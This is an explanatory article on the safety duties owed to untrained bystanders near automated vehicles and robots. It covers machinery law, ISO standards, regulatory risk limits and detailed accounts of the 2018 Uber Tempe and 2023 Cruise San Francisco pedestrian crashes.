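# Safety Obligations to Bystanders Who Have Not Consented or Been Trained

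## Bystanders, operators and acceptable risk

A bystander is a person who is exposed to a system's risks but does not operate or use the system and has not been trained for it. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi (a car for hire driven by an automated driving system) is a bystander. Other examples are a wheelchair user who meets a delivery robot on a narrow pavement and a family whose garden lies under a drone's route.

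Most of the rules for dangerous machines come from places where untrained bystanders were rare. In a factory, power station or rocket range, the person near the machine was usually an employee who had been warned and trained, and engineers could count that training as part of the protection. AI systems now drive, carry parcels and fly among people who have had no such warning or training. The protection that consent, warnings and training used to supply must now come from the machine's design, from limits on where it may go or, when those fail, from compensation. How far the designer must go depends on the acceptable risk, which is the level of remaining danger that a regulator, standard or ethical theory permits. Regulators in several fields have set numerical limits on this risk, usually stricter for the public than for workers.

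### What separates a bystander from an operator

An operator is the person or company that runs a system, such as the firm behind a robotaxi fleet. A trained operator is an individual who has been taught the system's dangers, such as the safety driver in a test car, who must watch the road and take over when needed. A user sets the system to work for their own purposes, by ordering a parcel or summoning a car, and a passenger is a user who rides in it. People move between these positions within minutes. For example, a passenger who gets out of a robotaxi and walks around the front of it becomes a bystander to the same car.

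Five things usually set the bystander apart, and consent is the most obvious. Informed consent is agreement by someone who knows the risk and is free to refuse it. The safety driver signed a contract and the passenger accepted terms of service. Their consent is imperfect, since people need wages and few read the terms, but each could have declined. Nobody asks the pedestrian to agree, and whether people tacitly consent by continuing to use the street is a question for moral theories of consent.

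Training adds practised habits to knowledge, such as standing in the right place, shutting the machine down and keeping clear when necessary. Bystanders almost never have these habits, and may have only some of the knowledge. Someone who reads the news may know that driverless cars operate in the city, but not what a particular car can detect, what its lights mean or whom to call when it stops across a driveway.

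Benefit is harder to assess. The operator earns money from a trip and the passenger gets home. The pedestrian gets nothing from that trip, but may gain from safer streets if automated cars crash less often than human drivers. Any such gain is spread across everybody and doesn't make up for the harm to a person the car hits.

Bystanders are also less able to avoid the risk than operators or passengers. A trained operator can press the stop button or resign, and a passenger can decline the next ride. A pedestrian can usually step aside, but a toddler or a person on crutches may not be able to, and the only way to avoid robotaxis altogether in a city full of them is to stay off the streets.

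These differences come in degrees and do not always occur together. A passenger in a moving car has consented but has no training and cannot get out. A regular robotaxi customer who is out for a walk knows the cars well and benefits from the service, but has not consented to the one now approaching. Rules have to work for people who lack all five, who are often children.

Researchers on human–robot interaction worked mostly with users in laboratories and were late to study this group. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a conference workshop proposal, called them incidentally copresent persons, or InCoPs, meaning people who do not seek out a robot but find themselves beside one. The category is slightly wider than "bystander". *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) includes pedestrians whose path a robot crosses, onlookers at a distance and workers who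 share a street with it, some of whom may well have had instruction. European drone law has a related category, the "uninvolved person", which depends on whether someone takes part in a flight or is aware of its safety instructions.

Zeng and colleagues surveyed 345 people in Germany and Japan about "existence acceptance", meaning passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. Respondents saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and a metre high, which moves at 0.3 to 0.8 metres a second (slower than walking pace), and rated how far they would accept such robots in their city. The averages were high, 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, although Japanese respondents saw more physical threat in the robot. The survey is decent evidence of attitudes but poor evidence of consent. Many people could refuse even when the average is high, and approval of a slow floor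 cleaner does not imply approval of a two-tonne car. The researchers also asked respondents for informed consent before showing them the picture, whereas nobody asks passers-by before they meet the real robot.

Bystanders also help robots get around. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes "accommodation work", in which people clear a path for robots and adjust their own movements, even though the makers present the machines as fully autonomous. When a robot gets through a crowd safely, that may be partly because the crowd accommodated it. The study also mentions early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. A designer who counts on bystanders to make way should therefore expect some of them to get in the way instead.

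### Operators and exposed persons in machinery law

European machinery law classifies people by what they do and where they are, regardless of consent. Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machinery. This is narrower than the sense of "operator" used above because it covers the people working with the machine but not the company behind them. An exposed person is "any person wholly or partially in a danger zone", and a danger zone is any area in or around the machine where someone's health or safety is at risk. A mechanic with an arm inside the casing is therefore both an operator and an exposed person. Bystanders have no separate category and are classed as exposed persons who are not operators.

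This has a clear advantage, because the duty to protect does not depend on why somebody came near the machine. But the regulation also sets a fixed order for the manufacturer's remedies, which puts bystanders at a disadvantage. The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards by design or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. It must then add protective measures, such as guards, against whatever remains. The last step is to inform *users* of the residual risk and tell them what training or protective equipment they need. A passer-by does not get these instructions or wear protective equipment. If a manufacturer would have left a risk to the manual in a factory, then in a street it must either address that risk in the first two steps or leave it with the passer-by.

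Other clauses also favour operators over bystanders. Where machinery has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the manufacturer must, where relevant, adapt it to respond to "people" appropriately, but the machinery need communicate its planned actions only to operators. A rule on starting gives bystanders more protection. If the operator cannot see that the danger zone is empty, and the controls cannot block a start while someone is inside, the machine must give a warning signal, and exposed persons must have time to get out or prevent the start. For mobile machinery, however, the European Union limits the rule on warning signals to reversing.

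For mobile machines that work without constant human control, the regulation provides for two forms of protection: an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, and equipment on the machine that detects people, domestic animals and obstacles. The two must be combined where the risk assessment requires it. A public pavement cannot be fenced off for a robot, so in practice bystanders' safety there depends on detection.

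The regulation binds manufacturers from 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly records, and repeals the older Machinery Directive on that date. Until then, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) applies, with nearly identical definitions of the operator and the exposed person.

### From the factory cell to the shopping centre

The baseline standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished installation, or "cell". A traditional cell is fenced, with a gate that stops the robot when opened, and only trained workers go in. From the 2000s onwards, manufacturers also sold collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people and need no full fence. ISO issued a technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. The methods it allows include stopping the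 robot when a worker enters its space, slowing it as the worker approaches, and keeping its force too low to cause injury on contact. For the last method, the specification sets limits for 29 points on the body, based on the pressure at which 100 healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain.

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, and the 2011 edition of Part 1 is no longer in force. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, the new Part 1 incorporates safety requirements for robots in collaborative applications and adds a method for testing the maximum force of the lower-risk class of robot. ISO still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the series.

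The new editions' exclusions matter more for bystanders. ISO (2025) excludes from Part 2 the hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access", and the scope of Part 1 (2025) has a similar exclusion that mentions people of all ages. The standard therefore doesn't cover a retired engineer on a factory tour, even one who understands the robot better than the staff do. Caution is reasonable because a force limit drawn from healthy adults is a doubtful guide to what a child or a frail person can bear, and an arm that would touch an adult's chest may be level with a child's face.

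ISO 13482 covers robots that meet the public. The edition in force dates from 2014 and deals with personal care robots. In June 2026 ISO still listed a second edition, for service robots in general, as under development, with a final draft awaiting approval. The earlier draft for public comment, ISO (2024), accepts that service robots need close interaction and physical contact with people. It has separate clauses on collisions, on a robot's autonomous decisions and on whether people notice the robot. A footnote warns that some of the quantitative data in older machinery standards may not suit elderly people and children. One of those standards sets the distance between a safeguard and a hazard based on how fast human limbs approach.

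The draft does not apply to flying robots or to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, leaves autonomous cargo transporters to a separate standard, and sets no requirements for service robots that take part in road traffic. Its protection therefore ends when a pavement robot crosses a road, where the danger to others and to the robot is probably greatest. The remedies also follow the familiar order of design, safeguards and "information for use", and bystanders get little from the last of these.

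Humanoid robots add a mechanical problem because cutting the power, the usual response to danger in a factory, makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto somebody. In 2025 ISO took up ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance actively to stay upright, but limited it to industrial use. ISO also has a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, which makes the same distinction as this section. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access, whereas people of "any age or ability" may encounter service robots. So far, the work on humanoids has defined public settings more than it has set rules for them.

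### How regulators have priced the difference

Standards for robots mostly cover how to reduce risk, but some regulators have set out how much risk may remain. The best-known scheme is in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2001. It divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever benefits the activity brings, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable", comparable to dangers that people treat as trivial in daily life. A risk in between is tolerable only if the people responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.

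The table gives the main limits, with the allowance for workers or site personnel divided by the allowance for the public.

| Limit | What it measures | Workers or site personnel | Public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit of tolerable risk | Risk of death per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| HSE, upper limit of broadly acceptable risk | Risk of death per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
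| Radiation dose limits | Whole-body dose per year | 20 millisieverts | 1 millisievert | 20 |
| US space launch, individual risk | Probability of casualty per launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| US space launch, collective risk | Expected casualties per launch | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 |

The tenfold gap between workers and the public in the British scheme applies only to the upper limit, above which the regulator forbids an activity outright. The lower boundary is one in a million for both groups, so the higher limit for workers does not mean that the regulator values their lives less. HSE calls the reasoning behind the upper limit "equity-based", meaning that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below that limit, HSE compares costs and benefits. Under such a scheme, saving many lives across a city with automated vehicles could not justify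 exposing one particular group of residents to a risk above the limit.

HSE calls these figures guidelines, however, and concedes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services, far below the ceiling for workers. The public's annual risk of death from gas, averaged over five years in the 1990s, was 1 in 1,510,000, but gas still caused public concern because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants in danger. The limit for the public applies only to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", and HSE first suggested the limits in a document on nuclear power stations. Faster takeaway delivery serves that interest less clearly than electricity does, although HSE counts personal convenience among the benefits for which people generally tolerate risks.

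King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* traces the older British radiation limit for workers, 50 millisieverts a year, to a 1977 estimate that such a dose would give about one person in 1,600 a fatal cancer. That was just inside the 1-in-1,000 ceiling, and the limit entered British regulations in 1985. Scientists later raised their estimates of the harm. At the now customary figure of about 5 per cent fatal cancer risk per sievert, 50 millisieverts would mean a risk of 1 in 400. The present worker limit of 20 millisieverts gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the public limit of 1 millisievert gives 1 in 20,000. The two figures in the table are therefore close to the general British limits, assuming a person receives the full permitted dose.

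Launch rules in the United States add a group between bystanders and operators. The eCFR's *Safety criteria* (14 CFR 450.101) sets separate limits for "neighboring operations personnel". In its 2019 proposal, *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements*, the Federal Aviation Administration defined them as members of the public located within a launch site or an adjacent one. They have no part in the launch, but they receive notice of it and have safety, security or other critical tasks to do at the site. Only some of the five differences between bystanders and operators apply to them, because they know about the danger and have a professional reason to be there. The rule therefore permits ten times as much individual risk for them as for other members of the public, but only twice as much collective risk.

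These limits apply per launch, while the British ones apply per year. A person exposed to the maximum individual risk from 100 launches in a year would face a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. This equals the British ceiling for the public, although a "casualty" can be a serious injury as well as a death. Risk adds up in the same way for any fleet, so robots that pose a minute risk on each trip may still pose an appreciable risk to a person whose front door they pass thousands of times.

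The UK Ministry of Defence (2013) suggests a similar gradation in its guidance on tolerable risk, with one set of criteria for trained personnel who work directly with a system, stricter ones for employees whose duties involve it indirectly, and the strictest for independent third parties such as the general public. Consent is only part of the reason for these gradations. Workers are adults, mostly in fair health, and go home at the end of a shift, while the public includes infants and the sick, who may be exposed day and night. HSE advises against new housing near chemical plants if the individual risk of death exceeds 10 in a million a year, and it uses different criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes because their occupants, though also members of the public, are more vulnerable.

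### Starr's factor of a thousand

The best-known attempt to measure how choice affects the risks people accept is "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", which the American engineer Chauncey Starr published in *Science* in 1969. Starr assumed that society arrives by trial and error at a rough balance between the risks and benefits of each technology, so that accident statistics reveal what people accept. Economists call this method revealed preference.

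For each activity, Starr estimated the risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure. Benefit was harder to measure. Starr used the amount the average participant spent on a voluntary activity, and the amount an involuntary activity contributed to a person's annual income. When risk was plotted against benefit, the activities fell into two bands, a voluntary one that included hunting, skiing and private flying, and an involuntary one that included electricity supply. At a similar level of benefit, people appeared to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they had chosen. Starr also found that accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people seemed to accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

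The weak point is the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Someone who keeps skiing has shown at least some willingness to take the risks of skiing. A household that stays connected to the grid, or a pedestrian who keeps walking to work, may have no realistic alternative, and the low risk they face may reflect cheap safety engineering more than their preferences. In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly what risks they found acceptable. Respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which casts doubt on treating existing risks as accepted. They tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar, controllable and well-understood ones. Since voluntary activities tend to have all these qualities, choice alone cannot explain the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary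 risks. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen had already reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions behind them.

The factor of 1,000 is therefore a poor basis for a safety limit, though the direction of the effect has held up better than its size. The much smaller ratios in the table, between 1 and 20, do not contradict the larger figure, because they compare workers with the public rather than skiers with householders. Work is less voluntary than a hobby but more voluntary than the use of a necessity.

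Rules are not always looser for risks that people choose to take. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license commercial providers of certain adventure activities, even though, according to HSE, the historic risk of death was low and regulators normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. Canoeing is highly voluntary, but the public wanted a very high standard of care because young people on such a trip depend on the provider's competence and have little means of judging it. A pedestrian in front of a robotaxi depends on its operator in much the same way, and has not chosen to take the risk.

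## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed a three-week training course, but Herzberg had no training and had not agreed to take part in a road test.

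The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), or 20 metres per second. Its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about three metres from the central median. The table shows how the system classified her from then on and the path it predicted for her. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the car's recorded speeds.

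| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 m | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
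| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors worked throughout, but the software failed to predict Herzberg's movement correctly. It predicted an object's path by combining the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right across the car's path, but after each reclassification the software treated her as stationary or, once a label had lasted a moment, as travelling along the adjacent lane.

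At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and only hard braking could have helped. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. The delay gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver that it had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. When the second ended, the software calculated that the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact,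 with less than four metres to go, and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

These limits probably made a large difference. In police tests, the car braked at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch. At that rate it would stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, roughly the distance that remained when the system recognised the emergency. Because brakes take a moment to act, full braking at that point might still have ended in a collision, but at a far lower speed.

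The Volvo also had factory emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The factory system did better than Uber's had, avoiding her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

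### Designing for people who cross anywhere

The most important fault for bystanders was Uber's failure to account for jaywalking. The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's observed movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

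Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The median beside the crash site was another reason to expect pedestrians, because its decorative brick pattern looked like a footpath, although signs on it directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 116 metres to the north. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted in a concurring statement that more than 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths nationally occur between intersections, away from crosswalks, and nearly 75 per cent occur in darkness.

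Uber had therefore identified the hazard and dealt with it by training its own staff. European machinery law did not apply, but its rule of addressing hazards through design first and training last makes even more sense on a street, where the company can train the operator but not the pedestrian.

Designers have a general obligation to make a machine safe for what untrained people foreseeably do around it, including careless or illegal acts. Arizona law already applied a similar principle to human drivers. Pedestrians outside a crosswalk had to yield to vehicles, but drivers had to take due care to avoid "any pedestrian on any roadway", even one who had failed to yield. An automated system designed to anticipate pedestrians only at crosswalks does not meet the standard the law sets for an ordinary driver.

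This obligation has limits. A car cannot avoid someone who steps out from behind a parked van a few metres ahead, and designers cannot list everything people might do in a road. But they can choose what the system does when it is unsure. Uber's software treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A more cautious system would have kept the record of the object's movement and slowed down while it was unsure.

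Braking violently for a hazard that does not exist is also dangerous, because the car may be hit from behind. Uber introduced the one-second delay to prevent such braking. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. Lower speed makes it easier to avoid both needless braking and braking too late. On the same road surface, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop in about 7 metres, so the system can wait longer before it has to brake hard.

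### How responsibility fell

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was continuously streaming a television show. The contributing factors the agency listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of safety drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The agency traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

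The remaining contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's own crossing. She crossed illegally in front of a vehicle whose headlights she could have seen, and the methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment, though the agency concluded only that the drug had "possibly" affected her perception and judgment. While her conduct helps explain the crash, it does little to excuse the design, because a system that is safe only around sober, law-abiding people does not protect many of those most at risk. Landsberg noted that about 40 per cent of pedestrians who die in crashes are under the influence of alcohol.

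Prosecutors dealt with Uber first. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with the company, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons and sent the case back to Maricopa County, recommending that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website.

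In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist reported that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her account of where she had been looking changed. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but its records showed no activity at the time. Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program.

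The criminal law thus punished Vasquez for failing to watch the road but did not punish Uber, which had relied on her to watch it. A critique by Visual Expert, a human-factors website, argues that the NTSB made a similar mistake, because its conclusion about Vasquez contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The criticism is only partly fair, since Vasquez broke a rule she knew and the NTSB did list Uber's failings. But the NTSB understated how predictable her lapse was by treating her inattention as the cause and Uber's neglect of a well-known human weakness as a contributing factor.

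### Can a safety driver make up for untrained bystanders?

An attentive safety driver would probably have saved Herzberg, which is the argument for relying on safety drivers. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site at night could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 194 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

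That calculation is for a driver, though, and even an attentive supervisor may react later than a driver would. A supervisor who sees a pedestrian has reason to expect the car to slow down by itself, and may not realise that it won't until little time remains.

Attention is also hard to maintain. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her last trip, she was looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of Mill Avenue, and nothing went wrong on that lap. Studies of air traffic control, industrial monitoring and aviation have found that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer, so a safety driver is likely to be least attentive when the car seems most reliable.

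Uber made this harder for its drivers. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. Uber also had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. It caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but the true number was probably higher.

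One trained operator can help protect bystanders if someone checks that the operator is paying attention and the car warns them in time. The operator's training cannot replace training for everyone outside the car, because what the operator knows about jaywalkers helps only while they are looking at the road. The operator's presence may even mislead bystanders, since someone crossing the street who sees a person behind the wheel will reasonably assume that this person is driving. Robotaxis that now run with nobody in the driver's seat rely on software for the protection Uber had expected Vasquez to provide.

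### The proposal to train pedestrians

In the months after the crash, some supporters of automated cars suggested that pedestrians should adapt. The most prominent was Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving start-up Drive.ai. "Please be lawful and please be considerate," Ng said in an article in the Los Angeles Times (2018). Ng argued that people had always adjusted to new forms of transport, learning not to stand on railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses because children may run out. In another interview, Ng said that developers should work with the government to ask people to behave lawfully, rather than build AI to cope with somebody on a pogo stick.

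Ng put only part of the burden on pedestrians. Drive.ai painted its cars bright orange, fitted them with screens that could display messages such as "Waiting for you to cross", and kept a safety driver on board. D Magazine reported that Ng compared the cars to ambulances, which people already walk and drive differently around. Others also favoured education. Shuchisnigdha Deb, a researcher at Mississippi State University, called for programmes to familiarise people with the vehicles. Maya Pindeus, who ran a company that modelled pedestrian behaviour, pointed to 1960s campaigns against jaywalking in Germany and Austria. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, but roads, cars and emergency medicine also improved greatly over that period, so the campaigns can account for only part of the decline.

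The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, replied that the industry had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. He wrote that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could prevent most of those deaths at once, without new cars. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that if automated cars were safe only when kept apart from people, the world already had that technology in trains. Ng's proposal also had a precedent. According to the historian Peter Norton, jaywalking had become a crime in most of the United States only because car manufacturers lobbied for it in the 1920s, partly to avoid strict speed limits.

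Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) make the fullest moral objection in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*. They accept that everyone on the road has some responsibility for their own safety and that of others, but object that developers would make pedestrians *primarily* responsible for avoiding harm from the developers' own machines. Industries have long blamed accidents on the operator, and Borenstein et al. argue that this blame shifts to the pedestrian when a car has no human operator.

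They apply the same objection to devices that pedestrians or cyclists would carry to help cars detect them. Such devices might help, and might even correct for software that detects some skin tones less reliably than others. But they would also threaten privacy, and some people would forget them, be unable to afford them or arrive from a city that did not use them. Designers might also come to depend on the devices, which would put anyone without one in more danger. Educating pedestrians carries the same risk. If a company assumes that pedestrians have learned to keep clear, its cars become more dangerous to children, visitors and anyone else who has not.

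Ng's comparisons with trains and school buses also fit automated cars imperfectly. A train cannot leave its track, so people know exactly where not to stand, whereas a car can go almost anywhere on a road. Around school buses, licensed adults adapt to the unpredictable behaviour of children, which is closer to what Ng's critics were asking of automated cars. Herzberg's death is weak evidence for educating pedestrians, since the law and the signs already covered what Ng wanted them to learn. A public campaign is worth having because it may well prevent some collisions, but a designer should not count on it when deciding whether a car is safe enough for the street.

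Uber and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, both said in 2018 that they aimed to build cars that could handle the world as it was, without relying on people to change their behaviour. Waymo had already seen how hard human behaviour is to predict when some pedestrians repeatedly stepped in front of its cars as a prank, apparently trusting them to stop.

### What changed afterwards

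Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The software now allowed for any pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and worked with Volvo so that the factory emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and braked in time to avoid her.

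The company also set up a separate safety department, put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes suggest the original faults were within Uber's power to fix, although the much lower speed also made the task easier.

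Public authorities did less. Tempe replaced the brick pattern on the median with rocks that were hard to walk on and added more signs. In July 2018 Pennsylvania published testing guidance that drew on the crash. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked companies to put a second person in the front seat or give a single driver enhanced training, but it did not require them to apply for a permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, still relied on voluntary safety reports. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, whereas 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require the reports and evaluate them, and that Arizona require developers to submit a safety plan for expert review before testing. Arizona had not changed its rules by then, so any other developer could still test there as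 Uber had in March 2018.

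## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that had charged for driverless rides since June 2022. Nobody was aboard, whereas Uber's test car had carried a trained person who could have stopped it. A human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

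Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, Exponent's in redacted form. Neither report assesses Cruise's wider safety practices. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to try to assess those practices.

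### The collision at 5th and Market

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi nearer the kerb. The light turned green about ten seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman. She then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time the car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman argues that accelerating may still have broken California law, which requires drivers to take due care around anyone in a crosswalk.

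Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The paths that the robotaxi's software had predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph without braking, and the robotaxi struck her 2.9 seconds later. The robotaxi's camera recorded the Nissan's impact, but within a second the software had stopped tracking her reliably.

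The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane when it was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) away. Exponent calculated that the car would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

Few human drivers could have reacted between the woman entering the robotaxi's lane and the impact. A driver who had seen the Nissan hit her would have had more time, and Exponent accepted that some would have braked or swerved. The police found the Nissan driver, who had fled, most at fault, and also cited the woman for a traffic violation. The robotaxi's share of the blame for hitting her is therefore debatable, but its next movement is much harder to defend.

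### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found three errors behind this movement: the system failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's position wrong.

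The software classified collisions using tracking data from just before the impact. By then it was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently, and the car's body hid much of the area around her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The car had braked because something was in the road ahead, which it was designed to treat as a possible vulnerable road user, but it then recorded a side impact instead of a person under the wheels.

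The system was programmed to pull out of traffic and stop after a collision it rated as minor. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman notes that the risk need not actually be minimal. The manoeuvre makes sense after a scraped door, but it was the worst available choice with someone under the car.

Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout the manoeuvre, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them. Her body resisted the car's motion and made the left front wheel spin. The system treated the spin as a vehicle fault and slowed the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. If it had not registered a fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

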